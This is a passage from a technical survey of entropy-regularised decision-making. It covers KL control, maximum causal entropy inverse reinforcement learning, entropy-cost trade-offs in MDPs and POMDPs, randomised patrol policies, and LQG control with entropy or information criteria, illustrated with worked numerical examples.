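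The error can be large. Suppose the next state has a remaining cost of 0 or 4, each with probability 1/2, and the controller cannot influence which occurs. The expected remaining cost is 2. KL control at τ = 1 gives −ln(½ + ½e⁻⁴) = 0.675, the same value as in the walk, because its formulation lets the controller change the probabilities by incurring a KL penalty.

Bušić and Meyn's remedy is to split the state into a part that the controller moves and a part that nature moves. The controller chooses probabilities r(y | x) for its own part, y, and pays only for departing from a nominal rule r₀. Nature's probabilities are the same with and without control, so they cancel from the divergence. In terms of costs and temperature, the optimal rule is

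r(y | x) ∝ r₀(y | x) exp(−E[ F(y, N) ]/τ),

where N is nature's part of the next state. The average over nature now sits inside the exponent, as it does in Q in the soft Bellman equation. This makes the controller evaluate nature's coin at 2 instead of 0.675.

The correction makes the method nonlinear, because it replaces pure KL control's ordinary average of z over nature's outcomes with a geometric mean, the exponential of the average of ln z. The eigenvector methods that solved the original model over long horizons therefore no longer apply. Bušić and Meyn start from an infinite temperature, where the nominal rule is optimal, and follow a differential equation that gives the solution at successively lower temperatures.

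The test case was a drone flying to a corner of a 15-by-15 grid in wind with five possible states, which makes 1,125 states in all. A laptop computed the whole family of policies in under an hour. Far from the target, the drone made little effort, most likely because it was better to wait for a favourable wind. Besides saving time, having the whole family helps in studying the trade-off between entropy and expected cost, which depends on how the policy changes with temperature.

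### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues reached the same equations while working on how to infer what people want from what they do. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) had modelled drivers' choices of route, where the data are noisy and no driver is perfectly consistent. An observer can record average features of the behaviour, such as the distance driven on motorways, but many policies share those averages. Ziebart and colleagues used Jaynes's principle to choose among them. The principle is better justified here than in Saridis's work, because the averages are measurements and the policy really is unknown.

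Random transitions make it harder to choose which entropy to maximise. The usual conditional entropy of the actions given the states conditions each action on the whole state sequence, including later states. If a person tosses a coin to choose between two doors that lead to different rooms, the next room reveals the door, so this entropy is zero. Causal entropy conditions each action only on the states and actions up to that moment, so in this example it is ln 2. In an MDP, causal entropy is the same as policy entropy. The 2010 paper maximises it subject to matching the observed feature averages. The solution is the soft-optimal policy for a cost that is a sum of the features weighted by the Lagrange multipliers. Replacing the smoothed minimum with the ordinary minimum in the procedure for computing this policy gives standard dynamic programming.

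Maximum causal entropy differs from the earlier 2008 method in how it treats risky choices. When transitions are random, the 2008 method weights an action by the average of exp(−cost) over its outcomes, while maximum causal entropy uses exp(−average cost). Suppose a person chooses between a certain cost of 1 and a fair coin flip between costs of 0 and 4. At τ = 1, the 2008 method predicts that the person takes the gamble 58% of the time, even though its average cost is twice as high. Maximum causal entropy predicts 27%. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) likewise describes the earlier method as implying risk-seeking behaviour in random environments.

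Ziebart and colleagues justify the causal version with a worst-case guarantee. They measure a forecast by its log loss, the average negative log probability it assigns to the actions that occur. Among all forecasts that use only past information, the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss over all behaviours consistent with the observed averages.

With expected cost as the only observed average, the proof is short. For the soft-optimal policy, −ln πₜ(a | s) equals (Qₜ(s, a) − Fₜ(s))/τ. Add this up along a run of *any* policy with expected cost K. Each expected Fₜ₊₁ inside Qₜ cancels against the next step's term, leaving

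log loss = (K − expected F₁)/τ.

This depends on the actual behaviour only through K. If the soft-optimal policy has expected cost K, the right-hand side equals that policy's entropy. No forecaster can then guarantee a smaller loss, because the actual behaviour might be the soft-optimal policy, and the loss against any behaviour is at least that behaviour's entropy.

Suppose a driver chooses among roads with tolls of 0, 1 and 2 and pays 0.5 on average. The maximum-entropy forecast gives the roads probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. Its expected log loss is 0.901 nats, whether the driver splits trips evenly between the two cheaper roads or takes the free road three times in four and the most expensive road otherwise. A forecast of the even split would have a loss of only 0.693 nats for the first driver but an infinite loss for the second, because it gives the most expensive road zero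 probability.

The same calculation links programs B and C. A policy's entropy cannot exceed the log loss of a forecast of it, so no policy with expected cost K has more entropy than the soft-optimal policy with that expected cost. This argument requires that a soft-optimal policy with expected cost K exists. The 2010 theorem assumes that every action has positive probability. If a demonstrator takes only the lowest-cost actions, this assumption fails and the multipliers have no finite solution.

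Whether this problem is convex, so that every local optimum is a global optimum, depends on which variables are used. The 2010 paper calls it convex because Ziebart and colleagues use the causally conditioned probability of a whole action sequence, and expected features are linear in that probability. Gleave and Toyer call it non-convex in general because they use the entries of the policy. Expected features are not linear in those entries, since the probability of taking one action today and another tomorrow is a product of two of them. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* similarly shows that maximising policy entropy while keeping reward above a threshold is a special case of a convex program, although earlier work had claimed otherwise.

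The 2010 paper includes a test on a simulated helicopter, with five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. A rival method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, performed poorly because no such function existed. Ziebart and colleagues learned a cost function by maximising causal entropy and then gave it to an ordinary optimal controller. Measured by the true cost, that controller is never worse than the demonstrations on average, and it was often better. The controller solves program A for the learned cost, so entropy was used only to infer that cost.

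Maximum causal entropy restricts the set of joint distributions before maximising, and *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) argues that the principle needs further justification. The worst-case guarantee holds regardless of that dispute, provided the transition probabilities are right. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, extended the principle's applications to equilibrium strategies in sequential games. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, still use it, with a soft Bellman equation, for very large populations of agents.

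### The entropy of actions and the entropy of paths

Maximizing policy entropy and maximizing path entropy can lead to different policies even when costs don't affect the choice. Suppose two actions have the same cost. Action A always leads to the same state, and action B leads to either of two other states with probability 1/2 each. Policy entropy is greatest when the decision-maker picks each action half the time.

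Path entropy counts the landing state as well. If B has probability b, the path entropy is the entropy of the choice plus b ln 2, since B adds a coin toss of its own. There are three possible paths, and the maximum comes from making them equally likely. This requires probabilities of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B:

| Policy | Policy entropy (nats) | Path entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A 1/2, B 1/2 | 0.693 | 1.040 |
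| A 1/3, B 2/3 | 0.637 | 1.099 |

In program C with path entropy and τ = 1, the decision-maker chooses B more often than A until B's cost exceeds A's by 0.693.

The general relation follows from the chain rule for entropy, which Gleave and Toyer use to separate the two sources of randomness. Write h(s, a) for the entropy of the next state after action a in state s. Then

path entropy = entropy of the initial state + policy entropy + E[ Σ h(Sₜ, Aₜ) ].

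The decision-maker cannot change the entropy of the initial state. Substituting the rest into program C, the quantity to minimise becomes

E[ Σ ( cₜ(Sₜ, Aₜ) − τ h(Sₜ, Aₜ) ) ] − τ × policy entropy.

Maximising path entropy is therefore the same as maximising policy entropy after lowering the cost of each action by τ times the entropy of its transition. The rest of the soft Bellman equation stays the same. At position 1 in Mahajan's example, the transition entropy is 0.693 nats for drifting and 0.562 nats for pushing. If the path ends with the last action, this difference breaks the tie on the second step and lowers the probability of pushing from 50% to 47%, because drifting leaves the next position more uncertain.

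When transitions are deterministic, h is zero and the two entropies differ only by the entropy of the initial state, so they favour the same policy. Otherwise, which entropy to use depends on the purpose of the randomness. Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy for inference, because a person's choice is no more random when the chosen action has a noisy outcome. A patrol that wants to be hard to follow has more reason to count transition noise, because an observer sees where it goes and not how it decided. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* goes further and counts only the randomness of the states, so randomising between two actions with the same effect adds no entropy.

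In program B, the adjusted costs are different at every target because the reduction −τh depends on the temperature. The constraint J = K still applies to the original costs, so a policy that meets the target on the adjusted costs will generally not satisfy the constraint.

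## 2006 to 2021: what the performance target does

The log-loss argument for maximum causal entropy shows that a soft-optimal policy solves program B when the target K equals that policy's expected cost. It does not show which targets have such a policy, or what happens at the others. A change of variables answers both questions because it makes expected cost linear.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the set of probabilities qₜ(s, a) that the process is in state s at step t and the decision-maker takes action a there. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes it for a finite horizon. No qₜ(s, a) is negative, and

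Σₐ q₁(s, a) = P(S₁ = s) and Σₐ qₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ qₜ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

The left-hand condition fixes the starting distribution. The right-hand condition makes the probability of acting in a state equal to the probability of arriving there. Any numbers that satisfy these conditions are the occupancy measure of a policy, given by πₜ(a | s) = qₜ(s, a) / Σ_b qₜ(s, b). This formula is undefined in a state that the process never reaches, but the policy's actions there affect neither cost nor entropy.

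In these variables,

J = Σ qₜ(s, a) cₜ(s, a) and H = −Σ qₜ(s, a) ln[ qₜ(s, a) / Σ_b qₜ(s, b) ].

Expected cost is linear, so program A is a linear program. Policy entropy is concave, meaning its value at a mixture of two occupancy measures is at least the same mixture of its two values. To see why, suppose a hidden coin flip before the start selects policy x with probability λ and policy y otherwise. The resulting occupancy measure is λqˣ + (1 − λ)qʸ. An observer who sees only the state is, on average, at least as uncertain about the action as one who also sees the coin, because extra information cannot raise average uncertainty. The entropy of the policy recovered from the mixture is the first observer's average uncertainty, so it is at least λH(x) + (1 − λ)H(y).

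The two sides are equal only if x and y choose actions with the same probabilities in every state that both reach. Since x and y start from the same distribution, they would then reach the same states with the same probabilities at every step, so their occupancy measures would be identical. Policy entropy is therefore strictly concave over the feasible occupancy measures. Program B has only one solution at each target, apart from choices in states the process never reaches, because a mixture of two different solutions would have the same cost and more entropy.

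Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved concavity for processes that run forever, where it is harder to see, and credited Ziebart and others with the finite case. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the property "hidden convexity" because it disappears when the problem is written in terms of the policy. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, show this loss with an example that has two states and two actions.

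### The entropy-cost curve

Let H*(K) be the largest policy entropy attainable at expected cost K. This curve is also strictly concave, because mixing the best occupancy measures at two targets gives a policy with the average of their costs and more than the average of their entropies. If every state offers the same n actions, the curve peaks at Kᵤ, the expected cost of the uniform policy, which chooses each action with probability 1/n. Kᵤ depends on the costs and transitions but not on any target.

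Program C can be drawn on the same graph. Minimising J − τH is the same as maximising H − J/τ, which is the height at which a line of slope 1/τ through the point (J, H) meets the vertical axis. Solving program C therefore means finding the highest line of slope 1/τ that still touches the curve. The policy at the point of contact also solves program B when the target K equals that policy's cost, since any policy with the same cost and more entropy would lie on a higher line.

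The converse needs concavity. Because the curve bends downwards everywhere, every point strictly between V* and Kᵤ has a line that touches it from above, and this line has a positive slope. The solution of program B at that target therefore solves program C for some temperature. There is only one such temperature. Two touching lines at one point would give two temperatures with the same soft-optimal policy, and by the soft-optimal formula this happens only if every policy costs the same. Between V* and Kᵤ, then,

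dH*/dK = 1/τ,

and the two programs trace out the same family of policies.

The touching lines also give a way to solve program B. Let F(τ) be the free energy from the start of the process. Every policy satisfies J − τH ≥ F(τ), so a policy with cost K has entropy at most (K − F(τ))/τ for every τ. For a single choice among actions that cost 0, 1 and 2, with K = 0.425, this bound is 0.993 nats at τ = 0.5, 0.832 at τ = 1 and 0.893 at τ = 2. The lowest bound over all temperatures is H*(K), reached here at τ = 1. The decision-maker can therefore search over τ alone, solving the soft Bellman equation once for each trial value. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) searches over multipliers in this way for problems with constraints on performance. After T iterations, both the gap to the optimum and the constraint violation are of order 1/T,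 up to logarithmic factors.

One can also trace the curve by fixing the randomness and minimising the expected cost. Lebichot, Guex and colleagues do this for routes through a network in *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018). They measure randomness by the KL divergence of the distribution over whole paths from that of a reference random walk, and note that minimising free energy is equivalent to minimising expected cost at a fixed divergence. As the temperature falls, their traveller goes from walking randomly to taking only least-cost paths. They treat an MDP as a network in which the environment fixes the transition probabilities at some nodes.

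### The range of targets

Here is the single choice among costs of 0, 1 and 2, for which V* = 0 and Kᵤ = 1:

| Temperature | Probabilities of the actions costing 0, 1 and 2 | K | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.425 | 0.832 |
| 0.2 | 0.9933, 0.0067, 0.00005 | 0.0068 | 0.041 |
| zero, as a limit | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Below V\*.* No policy has an expected cost below zero, so program B has no solution, however little entropy the decision-maker would accept.

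When the target is V\*, only the cost-optimal policies remain, and here there is only one. No positive temperature produces it, because a soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. In terms of the multiplier, the curve becomes vertical at this end. At K = 0.0068, entropy increases at a rate of 5 nats per extra unit of cost, and this rate grows without limit as K falls to zero.

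Each target K between V\* and Kᵤ has its own temperature, which rises with K. The cost limit is binding, so requiring J = K gives the same result as requiring J ≤ K.

When the target is above Kᵤ, the two requirements lead to different policies. Requiring J ≤ 1.5 gives the uniform policy, which has an expected cost of only 1. Requiring J = 1.5 raises the expected cost unnecessarily. As with Saridis's control laws at high targets, the most costly action becomes the most likely, and the corresponding temperature is negative. Few designers would want this, which is a reason to prefer the inequality when the target might be above Kᵤ.

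When optimal actions tie, the maximum entropy at the minimum expected cost can be above zero. In Mahajan's example with p = 1, pushing and drifting tie at position 1 with two steps to go. A controller can toss a fair coin there and still attain the minimum expected cost of 3, so H*(3) is 0.693 nats instead of zero. At τ = 1, the expected cost is 3.269 and the entropy is 1.275 nats. The uniform policy has an expected cost of 3.5 and an entropy of 1.386 nats.

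### When the two policies coincide

Suppose that costs matter, in the sense that the uniform policy costs more than V*. Then:

1. At K = V*, every solution of program B is cost-optimal. A cost-optimal policy solves program B if and only if no other cost-optimal policy has more entropy.
2. At any K above V*, no solution of program B is cost-optimal, whether the constraint is J = K or J ≤ K.

The first part follows almost immediately. The policies with J = V* are exactly the solutions of program A, so program B at this target maximises entropy over that set.

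For the second part, a policy with J = K > V* is not cost-optimal, by definition. Now suppose the constraint is J ≤ K. If K < Kᵤ, the curve is still rising at K, so any policy with a cost below K has less entropy than the best policy at K, and the solution has a cost of exactly K. If K ≥ Kᵤ, the solution is the uniform policy, whose cost is greater than V* by assumption.

If the assumption fails, every action the decision-maker could reach is cost-optimal. The uniform policy then solves program A, program B at K = V*, and program C at every temperature.

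A choice among actions costing 0, 0 and 1 shows why the first part needs its "if and only if". At K = 0, program B gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. This policy is cost-optimal, but so is always taking the first action, which has zero entropy and does not solve program B. Ordinary dynamic programming returns one action per state, so using it to solve program A will give a policy of this second kind. The two programs have the same solutions only if the cost-optimal policy is unique, and then it is deterministic.

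When K = V*, the constraint J = V* excludes every policy that is not cost-optimal, so a policy that maximised any other objective under this constraint would also be cost-optimal. Entropy only determines which of the tied policies is chosen. The decision-maker must also know V* to set the target, and finding V* is most of the work of solving program A. The same applies to Kumar's version of the equivalence, which uses the same target.

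When a process has several steps, tossing a fair coin at every tie does not always give the most random cost-optimal policy. Suppose two first actions are equally good, but only one of them leads to another tie between two actions. As in the earlier example of path entropy, the most random policy makes the three possible runs equally likely, so it takes the action leading to the second tie with probability 2/3. In general, one can find the most random policy by discarding every action that is not cost-minimising, setting the remaining costs to zero and solving the soft Bellman equation at τ = 1.

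Program C finds the same policy in the limit. Müller and Cayci proved, for discounted problems, that the soft-optimal policy tends to the cost-optimal policy with the most entropy as τ goes to zero. The limit depends on the procedure, though. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a procedure that estimates the value of actions at one temperature, acts at a higher one, and lowers both. The resulting policy is also optimal in the limit, but where it differs from the usual one, it does not have the most entropy.

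### Patrols with a reward floor

In *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006) posed program B for unmanned aircraft that watch over a region in a humanitarian crisis. An adversary may try to shoot down the aircraft, or attack food convoys while the aircraft are elsewhere. The designers do not know what the adversary can do, so they make the worst-case assumption that it knows the policy and can work out the aircraft's current state. Such an adversary could predict every action of a deterministic policy. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore maximise policy entropy, weighted by how often the aircraft visits each state, while keeping the expected reward at or above a minimum. If rewards are treated as negative costs, this is program B with J ≤ K.

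When the floor equals the maximum reward, the program returns the reward-maximising policy with the largest entropy. This observation, made in passing in 2006, is the first part of the coincidence result.

They also believed that the weighted entropy was neither convex nor concave, so that no efficient method was guaranteed to find the maximum. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* corrected this error, but their doubts were justified for a second measure in their paper, which adds up the entropies of the states without weighting them by visits. Suppose one policy visits a state with probability 0.9 and always takes the same action there, while another visits it with probability 0.1 and tosses a fair coin to choose between that action and one other. An equal mixture of the two visits the state half the time and takes the usual action on 95%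 of those visits, so its entropy there is 0.199 nats. This is below the two policies' average of 0.347, so the measure is not concave.

The mistake usefully led Paruchuri and colleagues to look for faster approximations. Their simplest method, CRLP, mixes the occupancy measure of the best deterministic policy with that of the uniform policy, in whatever proportion just meets the floor. This takes little computation because expected reward is linear in the mixture. But its entropy can't exceed the entropy-cost curve. For costs of 0, 1 and 2 and a target of 0.425, it gives 0.792 nats instead of 0.832, because it assigns equal probability to the two costlier actions, whereas the optimum assigns more to the action with cost 1.

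CRLP also forces the aircraft to visit every state that the uniform policy visits. The other approximation, BRLP, drops this requirement and sets only a minimum probability for each action once the aircraft is in a state. It then adjusts that minimum by binary search until the reward meets the floor.

The tests used ten MDPs with 28 to 40 states and randomly chosen rewards and transition probabilities. Maximum entropy averaged 8.89, and every method except CRLP reached it when the floor was about half of the maximum reward. Below that level the floor no longer binds, as with targets above Kᵤ. When the aircraft could not give up any reward, the policy was deterministic, as one would expect with random rewards, since exact ties are very unlikely. For floors between these two levels, maximising the weighted entropy directly gave about 10% more entropy than BRLP but took seven times as long.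 CRLP was four times faster than BRLP and lost about 18% of the entropy.

Paruchuri and colleagues also checked whether entropy reflects how hard the aircraft's actions are for an adversary to predict. They counted the average number of yes-or-no questions an adversary needs to identify the actions if it asks about the most likely ones first. The number rose with entropy, to about nine questions at an entropy of 8. This supports entropy as a measure of predictability but not of harm, since an adversary may care much more about some states than others. For that case, they suggest applying the randomness requirement only to the states at risk.

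### Runs without a fixed end

With a finite horizon and finitely many actions, entropy cannot exceed T ln n. Without a fixed end it may have no upper limit. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied the problem with constraints on expected reward. The longer version, *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, works out when a maximum exists. It maximises the entropy of the sequence of states, which is concave in the occupancy measure for the same reason as policy entropy, and it distinguishes three cases:

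- The maximum is infinite if some policy can keep returning forever to a state whose successor is random.
- It is unbounded if no policy can do that, but the process can stay as long as it likes in a part of the system that it is also able to leave. Entropy can then be as large as one wants, but no policy that uses the same probabilities at every step attains a maximum.
- In all other cases it is finite.

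The smallest example with unbounded entropy has one state and two actions, stay and leave. If the decision-maker leaves with probability δ at each step, the run lasts 1/δ steps on average. Its entropy is 1.39 nats for δ = 1/2, 3.25 for δ = 0.1 and 5.60 for δ = 0.01. The entropy grows without bound as δ approaches zero, but at δ = 0 it is zero because the decision-maker never leaves.

With a performance target, the entropy has a maximum again. If every step costs 1, the expected cost is 1/δ, so a target of K = 10 requires δ = 0.1 and the entropy is 3.25 nats. The curve is H*(K) = K ln K − (K − 1) ln(K − 1), and its slope, ln(K/(K − 1)), is positive at every K, so there is no Kᵤ and the constraint always binds. Each target above V* = 1 still corresponds to one temperature, which is about 9.5 at K = 10.

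The match can also fail because program C has no solution. Suppose the decision-maker has two ways to stay, each costing 1, and we count policy entropy. Each extra step then adds at least ln 2 nats, so the slope of the curve never falls below 0.693. Program B still has a solution at every target. But program C has none at temperatures of 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 and above, because the entropy gained by staying another step, multiplied by the temperature, is always at least the cost of that step.

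In their experiments, Savas, Ornik and colleagues bound the expected time to complete a task. In one grid world, an agent that sometimes slips sideways has to reach a goal while avoiding dangerous squares. The minimum expected time is about 14 steps. With a limit of 14, the agent randomises only among the fastest routes, which is program B at K = V*. With a limit of 60, it wanders over much more of the grid and still reaches the goal with probability 1.

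Another experiment kept the time limit at 33 steps and made the task harder by adding places to visit on the way. Entropy fell as the task grew, because the minimum time rose towards the limit. In the hardest task the minimum time equalled the limit, and the agent could still randomise a little. Entropy therefore depends on how far the target is above V*, and a designer can reduce that gap by changing the task as well as by tightening the target.

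They also compared their method with those of Paruchuri and colleagues on a random MDP with 200 states, where the agent could complete the task with probability at most 0.75. When the required probability was 0.5, an observer needed twice as many questions to predict the agent's path under their method as under BRLP. Paruchuri's direct method also did worse, because it counts only the randomness of the actions and does not use noise in the environment. This result favours state-path entropy for hiding a route, although the test measured how hard it was for an observer to predict the next state, which is close to what their method maximises.

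Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, object that total entropy can be finite only if the process eventually becomes deterministic. A robot that patrols indefinitely would be unpredictable at first and completely predictable later. They instead maximise the entropy rate, which is the long-run average entropy per step, subject to completing the task with probability 1. Their algorithm also runs in polynomial time.

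### Lowering the target in stages

Srivastava and Salapaka lower the temperature in stages, which amounts to solving program B with J = K for a series of decreasing targets. They use path entropy, so the curve peaks at the cost of the policy with the highest path entropy, which need not be the uniform policy. The rest of the argument still holds because path entropy is policy entropy plus a linear function of the occupancy measure and a constant.

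They consider only policies that give every action a positive probability. This excludes V* whenever costs matter, so their method approaches the cost-optimal policy but never reaches it. They describe the limit as deterministic, which is correct when the cost-optimal policy is unique. But if three actions have costs of 0, 0 and 1, their probabilities tend to 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

For an MDP with known costs and transitions, the decision-maker does not strictly need to go through the targets in stages. The problem at each target is convex, so the decision-maker could solve it directly, or solve program A if the only goal is a policy with the lowest expected cost. The stages are more useful when the problem also has unknown parameters. In the main example, a mobile network operator must choose where to put small 5G transmitters and how to route messages through them. Expected cost is not jointly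 linear in the locations and the routing, and it has many poor local minima.

At a high temperature the free energy is smoother, and its minimum gives a starting point for the next, slightly lower temperature. Srivastava and Salapaka compared this method with choosing the locations first and the routes afterwards, and reached costs as low as 65% of the two-stage method's. The comparison shows the value of solving for locations and routes jointly at least as much as the value of entropy. Convexity does not guarantee that lowering the temperature leads to the best locations, and they prove convergence only to a local minimum.

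### When the controller cannot see the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the controller receives observations that depend on the state but may not identify it, as when a patrolling robot has only noisy sensors. *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability* (Hibbard, Savas and colleagues, 2019) posed program B for this setting, with a floor on expected reward. Takashi Tanaka, a coauthor, was also studying how much information control requires. The extended version, *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, appeared in 2021.

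The 2021 paper proves that partial observation never raises the maximum entropy of the state sequence, even though the mistakes caused by poor sensors might seem to make a controller less predictable. A controller with perfect sensors can match the behaviour of one with noisy sensors by randomising its actions in the same way, and it can also follow policies that the other cannot.

Targets are much harder to handle in a POMDP than in an MDP. In an MDP, the designer can compute V* with a linear program and easily check whether a target is feasible. In a POMDP with a finite horizon, deciding whether any controller meets a given target is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient algorithm is known for such problems. With an infinite horizon and discounting, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. The designer may therefore be unable to tell whether a target is above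 V*, or by how much.

The problem remains convex only in an impractical form. A controller that remembers its whole history can be described by probabilities attached to complete sequences of observations and actions. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities and the entropy of the state sequence is concave, so the hidden-coin argument still works. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so the 2021 paper restricts the controller to a fixed number of memory states. The controller must then act the same way in all situations that lead to the same memory state, which introduces products of unknowns into the constraints. The paper's algorithm finds only a local maximum. The paper also gives a rule for updating the memory under which adding memory states increases the entropy.

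This restriction also affects the link between programs B and C. Choosing between two limited-memory controllers by a coin toss may require an extra memory state to record the result, so the entropy-cost curve for a fixed amount of memory need not be concave. Where the curve lies below a straight line between two of its points, a designer cannot reach the targets in between by varying only the temperature τ.

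Paruchuri and colleagues also considered a team of two aircraft that see different things and cannot communicate, so one aircraft's random actions can spoil the other's plans. Over three steps, the team's weighted entropy was 3.62 when it had to earn at least half of its maximum reward and 1.06 when it had to earn at least 90%. Unlike a single aircraft, the team did not reach maximum entropy even at the 50% floor. In one two-step case with a floor of 70%, cutting the miscoordination penalty to one-twelfth raised the entropy from 1.87 to 2.53.

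## 2014 to 2022: linear systems, where part of the classical solution survives at every target

At any target above V*, the entropy-maximising policy has a higher expected cost than the minimum-cost policy. In linear systems with quadratic costs, however, the two policies have the same feedback gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to the state. The gain is also the same when the designer minimises information instead of maximising entropy.

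### The classical gain

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the state x and the action u are real numbers or vectors, such as a drone's position error and the thrust that corrects it. The state evolves as

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ,

where w is Gaussian noise, and the cost of each step is quadratic in the state and the action. This is an MDP with infinitely many states and actions.

Take A = 2, B = 1, noise of variance 1 and a cost of ½xₜ₊₁² + ½uₜ² per step. Without control, the state doubles at every step. Dynamic programming works backwards as usual, and the cost to come stays quadratic. If reaching a state x′ costs ½Sx′² from then on, apart from a constant, then action u in state x costs

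Completing the square in u gives ½u² + ½S(2x + u)² = ½M(u − Lx)² + terms without u, where M = 1 + S and L = −2S/(1 + S).

The action that minimizes expected cost is therefore Lx, where L is the gain. One step earlier, S becomes 1 + 4S/(1 + S), which is a scalar case of the Riccati equation. Starting from S = 1 at the last step, the gains are −1, −1.5, −1.6 and −1.615, and they converge to −1.618 as S converges to 4.236. Over a long run, the minimum expected cost is 2.118 per step.

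Completing the square at every step also gives the exact cost of departing from the classical action. For any policy, random or not,

J = V* + ½ E[ Σ Mₜ(uₜ − Lₜxₜ)² ].

A performance target K therefore allows total squared departures of K − V* from Lₜxₜ. Entropy maximisation and information minimisation are two ways to use this allowance.

### Entropy: the classical controller plus noise

Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Optimal Density Control of Discrete-time Linear Systems and Schrödinger Bridges*, solved program C for a linear system without noise of its own, with quadratic costs on the actions and the final state. In state x, the soft-optimal policy draws the action from a Gaussian distribution with

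mean Lₜx and covariance τ(I + BᵀΠB)⁻¹,

where Π is the matrix version of S for the next step and I is the identity matrix. The mean is the classical action. The Riccati equation for Π does not contain τ, so the gain is the same at every temperature.

A one-step example with one variable shows why. Let the next state be x + u and the cost be ½u² + ½(x + u)². This equals (u + ½x)² + ¼x², so the action −½x minimizes it. The soft-optimal density is proportional to exp(−(u + ½x)²/τ), which is a Gaussian with mean −½x and variance τ/2. The expected cost under this density is ¼x² + τ/2. At x = 2, the minimum cost is 1, and the expected cost is 1.1 at τ = 0.2 and 1.5 at τ = 1.

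The same increase applies at every step. The noise variance is τ/M and each unit of variance costs M/2, so M cancels and the expected cost rises by τ/2 for each component of the action. With T steps and m components,

J = V* + mTτ/2.

The entropy term lowers the free energy by the same amount in every state. This constant shift does not change which action is best at earlier steps, so their gains stay the same.

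Program B can be solved directly from the budget. Given the state, uₜ has the same entropy as the departure uₜ − Lₜxₜ. Among departures with a given mean square, zero-mean Gaussian noise independent of the state has the most entropy. The best policy therefore adds such noise to the classical action and divides the budget equally among all components and steps. This is the soft-optimal policy with τ = 2(K − V*)/(mT), so every target above V* corresponds to exactly one temperature. There is no Kᵤ, because no uniform distribution exists over an unlimited range of actions.

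A designer who has solved program C at any temperature can recover the solution of program A by removing the noise. As K approaches V*, the noise vanishes and the entropy falls to minus infinity, as it did for Saridis's single adjustable gain.

Maximising policy entropy is also equivalent to maximising path entropy when a linear system has Gaussian noise in every direction. The entropy of a transition is then the same for every state and action, so path entropy is policy entropy plus a constant.

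### Information: the classical gain applied to an estimate

A controller with a low-rate radio link must receive state information often enough to meet the target, but each bit uses some of the link's capacity. In *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015) looked for the policy that uses the least information among those whose expected cost is at most K.

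They measured information by directed information, a quantity due to James Massey:

I(x → u) = Σ I(x₁, …, xₜ ; uₜ | u₁, …, uₜ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the current action gives about the states so far, beyond what earlier actions gave. Ordinary mutual information between the two sequences also counts the effect of actions on later states. In the earlier example of a coin toss between two doors, the mutual information is positive because the next room reveals the toss, but the directed information is zero because the toss does not depend on the state.

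Tanaka and colleagues proved that an optimal policy has three parts:

1. A linear sensor takes a measurement y = Cx + v, where v is Gaussian noise that the designer adds on purpose.
2. A Kalman filter, the standard recursive estimator for linear systems, combines the measurements into an estimate x̂.
3. The controller applies the classical gain to the estimate, u = Lx̂.

The gain comes from the same Riccati equation as before, which does not contain the target K. Only the sensor and filter depend on K. The sensor can be "virtual", meaning a computation that discards detail from a perfectly measured state.

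The proof starts with any policy that meets the target and replaces its joint distribution of states and actions with a Gaussian one that has the same means and covariances. A quadratic cost depends only on means and covariances, so the expected cost stays the same, and the information does not increase. It is therefore enough to search linear policies with Gaussian noise, which Tanaka and colleagues rearrange into the three parts.

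In the example where the state doubles, one can work out the answer by hand. If the estimate has error variance P, the best action is Lx̂ and the squared departure from Lx averages L²P. The expected cost per step is then 2.118 + 6.854P, so the target determines P. Between measurements, the error variance grows from P to 4P + 1, because the error doubles and new noise arrives. The controller knows its own action, so that adds no uncertainty. Bringing the variance back down to P takes

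½ log₂((4P + 1)/P) = ½ log₂(4 + 1/P) bits.

| Target K per step | Error variance P | Sensor noise variance | Least information (bits per step) | Information used by the entropy-maximising policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.056 | 0.058 | 2.23 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.420 | 0.499 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.150 | 1.447 | 1.14 | 1.17 |

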